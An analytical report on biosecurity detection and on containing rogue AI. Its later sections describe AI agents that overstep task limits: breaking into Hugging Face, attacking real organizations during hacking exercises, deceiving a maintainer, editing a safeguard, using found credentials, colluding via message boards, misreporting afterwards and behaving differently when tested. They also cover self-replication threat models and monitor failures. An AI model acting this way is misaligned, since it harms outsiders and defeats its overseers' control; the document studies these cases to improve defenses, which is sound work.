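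Most reads from sewage come from bacteria and other harmless things. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Predicting virus relative abundance in wastewater* therefore defines RA(1%) as the fraction of reads that match a virus when 1 percent of people have it, or have caught it in the past week. If the fraction rises in proportion to infections, the expected number of matching reads is

E = N × RA(1%) × (i / 1%),

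where N is the total number of reads and i is the percentage of people who caught the virus that week.

The Observatory's researchers estimated this fraction for 11 human viruses from four sets of wastewater data. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* announces the study's publication. In an earlier version of the study, estimates for the same virus differed between data sets by a factor of ten to a thousand. Estimates for SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid, ranged from about 10^−10 to 10^−7.

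The cost varies enormously across that range. Suppose a laboratory needs ten matching reads to raise an alert, and a billion reads cost $1,000. The table shows how much sequencing the laboratory would need to detect a virus when 0.1 percent of people catch it in a week (1,000 new infections in a city of a million).

| RA(1%) | Reads needed | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−7 | 1 billion | $1,000 |
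| 10^−8 | 10 billion | $10,000 |
| 10^−10 | 1 trillion | $1 million |

If infections double every three days, sequencing ten times as many reads would detect the virus about ten days (3.3 doublings) earlier. At that rate, infections grow about fivefold in a week, so a laboratory that delivers its results a week sooner gains as much as one that sequences five times as many reads.

The laboratory then has to decide which of its reads are suspicious. Software can look for sequences that resemble known viruses or show signs of engineering. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* proposed a more general method of comparing each week's sequences with historical levels and looking for exponential growth. Because a pandemic virus has to spread, growth is a good sign of danger even when nobody knows what the virus does. But harmless sequences can also grow, such as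 those from a plant virus that reaches the sewers when a new crop comes into season. The method would also miss an agent like anthrax, which sickens people without spreading from person to person.

Nasal swabs contain much less irrelevant material than sewage, but each covers only one person. If one arriving traveler in a thousand is infected, swabs from 1,000 travelers have a 63 percent chance of including at least one infected person, and swabs from 3,000 have a 95 percent chance. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began collecting swabs from volunteers at airports in 2021 and later added wastewater from aircraft. The Observatory continues its work under the name SecureBio Detection. Nobody has yet built a network as large as the worldwide one that the Consortium proposed.

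### Vaccines, drugs and clean air

Once researchers have a pathogen's genome, designing a vaccine is a bounded task. A program receives the genome, proposes molecules that might train the immune system to recognize the pathogen, and ranks them. AI models that predict protein shapes make this easier. In 2022, South Korea approved a Covid vaccine built around a protein particle that scientists at Baker's institute had designed on computers.

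Design is rarely the slowest step, however. Moderna settled the sequence of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later. An AI system that did the design in a minute would have saved two days. Such a system could save much more time by choosing candidates less likely to fail in trials, or by designing vaccines in advance for whole families of viruses.

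The ricin trial suggests that protein design tools, like programs that find software flaws, can also help an attacker. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* lists safeguards developers could build into the tools, such as limiting access, logging use and refusing certain requests.

Clean air protects people before anyone has identified the pathogen. In a well-mixed room, the amount of airborne virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which fresh air, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove it. If a room gets two air changes an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of six more, the amount of virus falls to a quarter. In the standard Wells–Riley model, where the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose), this would reduce a person's chance of infection from 40 percent to about 12 percent.

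A filter doesn't need to identify the virus, just as the seL4 kernel didn't need to identify the red team's programs. But a filter does little to protect two people talking face to face, and it doesn't protect against diseases that spread through food or touch.

### A pathogen evolves but does not plan

A virus mutates at random, and the variants that spread best become more common. These variants can get past a defense, as Omicron did when it infected large numbers of vaccinated people. But a virus can't anticipate a vaccine, wait until laboratories close for a holiday, or avoid a city because its sewage is monitored. Each intermediate form on the way to a new variant also has to survive and spread.

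Doctors exploit this when they treat HIV with several drugs at once. If one in 100,000 copies of the virus resists any given drug, and the resistances are independent, only one in 10^15 resists all three drugs in a combination. Doctors don't need to model a scheming opponent, and drug companies can take months or years to develop the next drug. The premises about prediction and adaptation are therefore much weaker for natural disease than for network intruders.

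Before releasing a pathogen, an attacker can divide his orders among several companies, choose a supplier that doesn't screen, and pick a time and place where an outbreak would be hard to notice. After the release, the pathogen spreads or fails to spread without his guidance, although he could try again.

According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio has two goals for 2030. It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders, and it wants attackers to remain unsure which suppliers would let an order through. The second goal matters as much as the first. If 80 percent of suppliers screen, an attacker who picks one at random has an 80 percent chance of being screened, but he can avoid screening entirely if he knows which suppliers don't do it. The American policy may make it harder to keep attackers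 unsure, since customers need to know which suppliers are certified and an attacker could consult the same list.

Surveillance programs could make timing harder to exploit by varying where they take samples and keeping the schedule secret, as airport police do with patrols. To catch split orders, a service could search different companies' sales records for dangerous combinations, report them, and stop. It would need no power over the customers, but it would need access to orders that companies may regard as trade secrets. Monrad and colleagues also warn that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

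### Where people still have to decide

Some links between these functions can be automatic because a false alarm would, at worst, waste some money and computing time. For example, a suspicious read can trigger more sequencing of the same sample, and a new genome can go straight to a program that designs vaccines.

False alarms do much more harm at other links. An alert may lead officials to close airports, and a flagged order may lead the FBI to visit a scientist. As with isolating a computer, an automatic response makes sense only if a real threat is likely enough to justify the harm a false alarm would do. Both the likelihood and the harm are hard to estimate for a new virus. Officials also have to weigh things that sequencing can't measure, such as whether people will obey an order to stay at home. They usually have at least a few hours to decide, and testing a second sample may help them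 far more than deciding quickly.

An outbreak forecast can change what it predicts, like a crime forecast that police act on. If a program forecasts 10,000 cases and people stay home as a result, there may be only 2,000. The program was not necessarily wrong, and officials could make a bad mistake if they ignore its next forecast because of the difference. They need a forecast for each policy they are considering, and they have to choose the policy themselves.

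People also decide what the services look for and who may see the results. NIST will maintain the list of sequences that screeners must flag, so an omission would affect every certified supplier. According to The Tech, when Horvitz's team brought its ricin results to a workshop in 2023, the National Security Council's biosecurity lead advised against distributing them. The researchers fixed the software before publishing and still restrict access to the data. A rule could cover some of these cases, but somebody has to judge whether a new finding would help defenders more than attackers.

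## Does stopping a self-replicating AI require another AI to hunt it?

An AI system that spread from computer to computer could copy itself like a virus and plan like a human intruder. If its copies hid from defenders and moved whenever someone came close, stopping them might seem to require a pursuer, meaning an autonomous system sent to find and disable a rogue AI across networks. A pursuer would have a wide task, work for weeks or months, choose its own methods and need permission to enter other people's computers, so it would be an agent by all four properties.

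### From escape to a hidden population

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, describes how the threat might develop. In the first stage, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leave its developer's control. Someone may steal them, the developer may publish them, or the model may copy itself to outside computers.

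In the second stage, agents running on those weights get money and spend it on computers that run more copies. METR's example is business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a supplier or manager to get a payment. METR estimated that rogue agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of the proceeds of this fraud. The agents couldn't openly sign a contract for a data center, but METR thought they could probably get past basic identity checks or buy ordinary gaming hardware.

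In the third stage, the agents spread over many small groups of computers, so losing one group hardly matters. METR consulted experts and concluded that agents that competently used known anonymity methods could probably hide most of these groups from the authorities. In the last stage, the population is large enough to do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks.

METR found no decisive barrier to any of this, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will happen. Rogue agents would have to compete for victims with criminals who use the same models. METR's pessimism about shutdown also applies to a population that is already well hidden. Before the population is hidden, a cloud company can switch off a copy within minutes of learning which server it is on.

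### What models can do so far

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divided replication into four abilities: getting resources, copying out weights, installing a copy on a new computer, and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 task groups, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed more than half the tasks at least once in ten tries. It did well at renting cloud computers but poorly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating on its own. By the end of 2025, it reported that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent.

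In a more recent study, Anthropic researchers tested whether a rogue model would need a data center, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The AI That Refuses to Die*. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. In another experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to install a model on eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

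The researchers had made these devices easy to enter, and GLM-5.2 was installing a smaller model rather than itself. So nobody has shown a small model spreading on its own through ordinary household devices. Anthropic's researchers estimated that small models could be able to do this by the end of 2026.

Forecasts of the wider danger differ greatly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) contrasts this with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that could enable a loss of control. The safety report came out before most of the year's models, so it is weak evidence against a warning about later models.

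### The speed that removal needs

Suppose that copies double every 10 days when nobody interferes. Each copy then produces new ones at a rate of

b = ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.069 per day.

If the average copy survives for T days, it produces bT new copies in its lifetime. The population shrinks only if this number is below one, just as an epidemic shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person. The condition is therefore

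T < 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4 days.

The table assumes that each copy has the same chance of removal every day.

| Average survival | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Doubles every 19 days |
| 20 days | Doubles every 36 days |
| 14.4 days | Stays the same size |
| 10 days | Halves every 23 days |
| 5 days | Halves every 5.3 days |

With an average survival of five days, 10,000 copies would fall to about one in 70 days. The formula doesn't include what removes the copies, so a clerk at a cloud company who closes fraudulent accounts would be as effective as a brilliant pursuer who closes them equally fast. If copies doubled every hour, however, their average survival would have to be below about 87 minutes for their number to fall, and the clerk would need a program with standing authority to close accounts.

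A few well-hidden copies can keep the population growing even when defenders remove most copies quickly. Suppose that nine copies in ten last 5 days, but one in ten hides well enough to last 200. The average survival is then 24.5 days, and the population grows. Even if the defenders removed the visible copies instantly, the average would still be 20 days. If the visible copies still lasted 5 days, the defenders would have to find the hidden ones within about 99 days on average to shrink the population.

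This calculation assumes that hidden copies multiply as fast as the others, which is doubtful, since stealing money and renting computers leaves traces. If hiding made them multiply half as fast, the population would barely grow. But copies might also get better at hiding. In another of Anthropic's experiments, successive copies of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each inherited notes on what the earlier ones had tried. Copies could just as easily pass on notes about which hiding places had failed.

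### Hunters and vermin

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, who co-wrote the proposal to base security on physical limits, examined three ways to fight an AI that had already spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized "tool AI". One kind of tool AI, a hunter-killer, would search networks for the rogue AI and destroy it. Another, "digital vermin", would spread quickly through computers and use up the resources the rogue AI needs, which might also expose it.

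A hunter AI makes the most sense against hidden copies of a rogue AI. Unlike a fixed scanner, it could follow payments, notice unusual electricity use and try a new search when the old one failed. It could also work at the rogue AI's speed. But Gruetzemacher, who summarizes both ideas, thinks a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting. If so, it would not be a bounded service, even if it were called a tool.

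The hunter would also have trouble recognizing its target. If the rogue AI were a copy of an open-weight model that thousands of companies run legally, its files would be identical to theirs, so the hunter would have to judge each copy by what it was doing. If one in 1,000 servers running the model were rogue, and the hunter mistook 1 percent of the innocent servers for rogue ones, it would destroy about ten innocent servers for each rogue one.

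Digital vermin would need hardly any intelligence, because they would only have to copy themselves and keep processors busy. But a program with very little goal-directedness can still be dangerous if nothing limits where it goes. The vermin would slow down a hospital's computers, for example, along with the rogue AI's. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer was unsure that vermin could compete with a rogue AI.

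Existing programs could do much of a hunter's work. Antivirus scanners could look for a known rogue program on millions of machines, with the owners' permission. Cloud companies can search their own servers, and banks can search their own accounts. None of these searches would require the authority to break into anything. They would miss devices that nobody scans, such as old TV boxes, and someone would have to connect the findings from different services.

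### Cutting off computers, networks and power

Defenders can also make it harder for copies to multiply. If stricter identity checks lengthened the doubling time from 10 days to 20, the population would grow only if copies survived more than 28.9 days on average. If the copies couldn't multiply at all, any rate of removal would eventually eliminate them.

Gruetzemacher bases his containment plan on this idea. He lists five things an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Defenders who cut off its access to these don't have to find every copy first. How they should cut it off depends on whether they face an accident or an adversary.

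In an accident, AI systems may react to one another too fast for people to follow, even though none of them is trying to escape control. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. US stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. A circuit breaker for AI systems should leave them disconnected if it fails.

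An adversary would adapt to a circuit breaker and wait for it to reset. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to authorize increasingly severe measures against a rogue AI that resists control, and to keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

| Level | Measures against an adversary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems, up to one data center; AI countermeasures | Local disruption |
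| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network; disabling robots | Serious damage to the economy |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic, possibly affecting billions of people |

A circuit breaker is a bounded service that operates within narrow limits. The highest level, by contrast, is used rarely and does enormous damage, and Gruetzemacher generally opposes automating the decision to use it because a false alarm would be a disaster. The division is less helpful at the start of an incident, when people may not yet know whether it is an accident.

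Two of Vermeer's options belong near the top of this ladder. Shutting down the entire internet would be particularly difficult because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no one can turn them all off. Gruetzemacher points out that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, although copies would probably keep spreading. It would also cut off the people and scanners looking for them.

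An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. In 1962, an American test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out some of the streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometers away. But the pulse reaches only as far as the horizon. For an explosion at 100 kilometers, the horizon is about 1,100 kilometers away in each direction, so covering all the world's land would take at least 38 explosions, even if the areas they covered never overlapped. The pulses might leave shielded computers with their own generators running while cutting power to hospitals and water pumps.

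Containment also leaves copies behind. A rogue AI might store dormant copies on household devices and restart when the network comes back. Gruetzemacher would therefore use a hunter-killer only after containment, if at all. By then the copies could no longer spread freely, so defenders would have less reason to give a machine broad authority to act quickly. They could search one building at a time or replace the equipment. He considers replacement the safest option but unlikely because of the cost.

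### Programs that removed other programs

An unknown programmer has already released something like a pursuer. In August 2003, the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows, and Microsoft later counted at least 8 million infected computers. A week after Blaster appeared, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and looked for other computers to enter. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

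Welchia was meant to help, but its constant searching flooded networks, disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and slowed the US Navy and Marine Corps's intranet. In September, it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Welchia had a narrow task, a fixed method and an end date, but nothing limited which machines it entered or how much traffic it produced, and the machines' owners had not agreed to let it restart them.

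Police have since removed malicious programs while working under much tighter limits. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had infected computers around the world with PlugX, a program that spread partly through USB drives. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over an internet address that the infected machines contacted for instructions. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command, obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania and had the command sent to infected computers in the United States. By January 2025, this had removed PlugX from about 4,258 of them.

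| Operation | Machines | What the remover could do | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia (2003) | Any vulnerable Windows computer it reached | Delete Blaster, install a patch, restart, spread | Overloaded networks |
| Microsoft Exchange (2021) | Hundreds of US servers | Delete particular files that gave hackers access | The original flaw and any other malware |
| Qakbot (2023) | More than 700,000 identified, over 200,000 in the US | Uninstall Qakbot | Other malware, and operators still at large |
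| PlugX (2025) | About 4,258 in the US | Make PlugX delete itself | Infected USB drives |

None of the three police operations needed a program that chose its own targets or methods. Courts authorized one kind of deletion on specified machines, and FBI agents could test the deletion first. This is good evidence that removal can be a bounded service when defenders know what to remove and can reach it.

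A rogue AI might not have the weaknesses that defenders exploited in PlugX and Qakbot. Both contacted servers that defenders could take over, and PlugX also had a built-in off switch. The police operations were also slow. Eleven months passed between Sekoia's takeover and the first PlugX warrant, during which a population doubling every 10 days would have doubled more than 30 times. The FBI responded to the Exchange flaw within about six weeks of its disclosure, which is much faster but still longer than 14.4 days. Judges could approve a standard procedure in advance for known kinds of rogue program, but an American warrant would still not give the FBI general authority over computers abroad.

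A pursuer that crossed borders anyway could look like an attack by the country that sent it. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

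Defenders faced that problem in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment, and the agents were looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI had already seen several signs of trouble. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software, and had used it to reach the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on July 7. A day later, the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

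This first response resembled a circuit breaker with a quick reset. It failed because OpenAI had not understood what the agents were doing, and the agents found another way to do it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the response did not know why the message board mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They went from access to one machine to administrator-level access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security system uses a language model to sort alerts, and the connection between several alerts revealed the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff closed the flaws, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced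 the stolen credentials.

Other AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. This was bounded work, with a log as input and an account of the attack as output.

Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents they were when it disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible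 when Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because of the attack. OpenAI's Artifactory address also appeared in Hugging Face's records.

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked the hacking test and cut off the research environment's internet access. By July 23, they had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights, and on July 25 they stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. These details come from OpenAI, which, according to Fortune (2026), had asked the independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13.

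Nobody sent another AI to hunt the agents. Each company worked on its own computers, using AI to find and explain the activity while people decided how to respond. This was an easier case than METR's because, although the agents had taken over machines elsewhere, the model that controlled them still ran at OpenAI, where one owner could switch it off. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, nevertheless counts the incident as a significant loss of control because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Bruce Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and says there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese.

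Fifteen days passed between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the shutdown reported on July 23. If copies doubled every 10 days, an average survival of 15 days would have been slightly too long to keep their number from growing. Eleven of those days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to the agents, so better detection would have saved far more time than faster removal. Even on its own computers, OpenAI took until July 29 to find and shut down another version of the model that was still running.

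## Do AI components stay within the tasks they are given?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be solving hacking exercises on an isolated network. A defense made of bounded services needs each component to do only its own task, but many of today's components are general models like these. When a developer tells such a model to sort security alerts, it can still write code, explain contracts and imitate a bank clerk.

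### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

In section 21 of his report, Drexler uses translation to argue that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. He adds that nobody has to define the task formally. A translation system learns what a good translation is from millions of examples, even though no programmer could write down a definition.

The argument works for translation because three conditions hold. The system can affect the world only by returning text. Its training rewarded good translations and never rewarded getting results by other means. The intended method nearly always works, since almost any sentence has an acceptable translation.

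An AI agent that does security work may meet none of these conditions. It has a command line and often a network connection. Its developers have usually trained it by reinforcement learning to finish difficult tasks, which can reward methods nobody planned. Some of its tasks are nearly impossible by the intended method. Drexler saw part of this problem. He thought open-ended learning could produce skills for bounded tasks, but warned that this kind of training carried its own risks.

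### Hacking exercises that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, over 122 runs. It let the agents use the internet to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 therefore went outside the task in about one in five of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

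In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave people on the internet alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. Problems with the instructions don't explain every case, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

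Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. He is right that AISI had removed the main barriers. The runs are informative about bounded services for that reason, because they show what can happen when nothing outside the model keeps it within its task.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises, and it later found a fourth case from January. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as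 real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns of that scenario.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that the internet they saw was simulated. It changed its mind after further experiments. Researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise.

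Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in everyday work. It analyzed a million tasks done by coding agents, and most of the incidents it flagged came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' motives, although a monitor is less likely to flag an agent that hides what it is doing. A hospital that loses its backups suffers the same harm whatever the agent intended, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions can help with a misunderstanding, but they would do little against a hidden goal.

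### How far instructions help

AISI then built a test to measure this behavior safely. It gives a model a hacking challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, in a setting where internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulate the tools and the internet, so the model can't reach a real system.

The test looks for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software the victims install. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack on targets outside the challenge in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Part of the difference may reflect skill rather than willingness, because these figures count completed attacks.

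Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attack rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate is well below the 29.2 percent that AISI published later, so the thirtyfold reduction is more informative than either rate alone. At 0.4 percent, a security center running a thousand equally difficult jobs a day would still launch about four attacks on outsiders daily.

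Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Requiring a component to ask before acting is therefore of little use unless a person, or a program that refuses by default, answers the request.

Astra may also have attacked because it realized that the targets were simulated. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, accept that this may explain some of the behavior but remain concerned. The Mythos 5 case supports their concern, because that model also said it was in a simulation but was wrong.

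OpenAI's own tests of the same two models give a much better impression of Astra. The table shows how often each model overstepped.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking outsiders during a hard hacking challenge | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Trying to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
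| Attacking a nearby server during a nearly impossible challenge | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious overstepping in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than its predecessor in all four of OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Both results can be correct, because three of OpenAI's tests involve either a restriction the model has just encountered or a particular server planted nearby, whereas in AISI's the model can choose from the whole simulated internet. To find out whether a component will keep to its task, a developer therefore has to test it in conditions close to those of the actual job.

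Even then, the model may behave better because it recognizes the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of this kind of behavior.

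Other models have the same problem. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes broke a rule or went outside the scope of a hacking task. There was no clear trend with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. When researchers asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A supervisor therefore can't rely on asking a component whether it stayed within its task.

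An intruder can also give the component instructions. A service that sorts alerts has to read emails and logs that the intruder partly wrote, and the intruder can hide commands in them. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on agents that used computers and wrote code. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed 27 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent against Astra. Astra is a clear improvement, but an attacker who can send a hospital a thousand emails has many more than 15 attempts.

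### Would the components collude?

If a component might go beyond its task, its owners can have other components check its work, but the components might then collude against the owners. In section 20, Drexler argues that collusion is fragile even among superintelligent systems, and that a group of them can be trustworthy even if no single member is.

Suppose one model writes a patch with a hidden flaw and four others inspect it. The flaw gets through only if none of the four reports it. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of reporting it, the flaw gets through about 6 percent of the time. If the four are copies of one model and always make the same decision, it gets through half the time.

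For Drexler's argument to work, the checkers have to differ in ways that affect their decisions. They also need an incentive to expose one another's faults, such as training that rewards it, and they must not be able to coordinate privately. Someone also has to act on what they report. A company that builds every component from the same model and lets them all write to the same folder meets few of these conditions.

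The 2026 cases show that agents will use such a channel. During AISI's July runs, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. OpenAI has since tested how models react to a simulated message board where posts encourage them to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of samples and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

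This evidence shows that separating the components takes deliberate work. It doesn't refute Drexler, because the agents in AISI's runs were all working on the same challenge and had no reason to expose one another.

A checker can also fail without colluding. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. One remedy is to hide the reasoning from the checker, as in the alert-triage design, where the adversary can't see the strategist's reasoning. But OpenAI notes that a monitor seeing only actions has trouble distinguishing deliberately poor work from a mistake. A defender could use both kinds of monitor and call a person when they disagree.

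### Limits outside the model

An instruction restrains a model only if the model follows it. Owners can also enforce a limit from outside, for example by disconnecting the network cable. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but somebody has to set it up correctly and deny the model access to whatever enforces it.

Isolation failed in three different ways in 2026. AISI had left internet access open on purpose, Anthropic wrongly thought it was closed, and OpenAI's agents found a way out. Only OpenAI's case involved agents breaking through a barrier. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. In AISI's case, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems.

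A simple check could prevent a mistake like Anthropic's. Before each run, a program could try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and cancel the run if it succeeded. This would check only the boundary between the agent's machine and the internet. Mathur reports that AISI turned the internet off for its later Zero Energy test, but that did not address the configuration mistake inside the simulated network.

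Permissions are useful only if the component can't obtain credentials it wasn't given or change the safeguards that restrict it. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret credential in a running service and used it to read messages as that service. In another task, a safeguard blocked Astra from deploying unreviewed code, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception. The owners could have prevented both by storing the credential and the safeguard where Astra had no access.

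The evidence on budgets is indirect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy cost $168, so a $50 cap like the one on the repair system Atlantis would have stopped it long before it succeeded. Budgets are therefore a good defense against long, exploratory attacks, but not against a single destructive command, which costs almost nothing.

Time limits have a similar weakness, because a component can do harm before its time runs out. Anthropic's seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a four-hour limit would have ended all of them early, though perhaps not before the first break-in. It is harder to control what a component leaves behind. In another simulated task, a user asked Astra for an hourly helper to monitor and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission, turned off the approval of individual actions and scheduled it with no end date, although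 Astra's own job had a definite end. The time limit therefore has to cover every account, file and program that the component creates. The simplest way is to erase its whole workspace and cancel its credentials when the job ends.

Owners can also put a filter between the model and its tools. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, and that its newer live monitors reliably catch such behavior. But defenders may be unable to use the strictest filters, because these can hinder their work, as they did for Hugging Face's investigators.

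AISI paused its riskiest tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests, and said that AISI could resume most of its work. AISI (2026) now holds that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, a standard that would also suit a defensive service.

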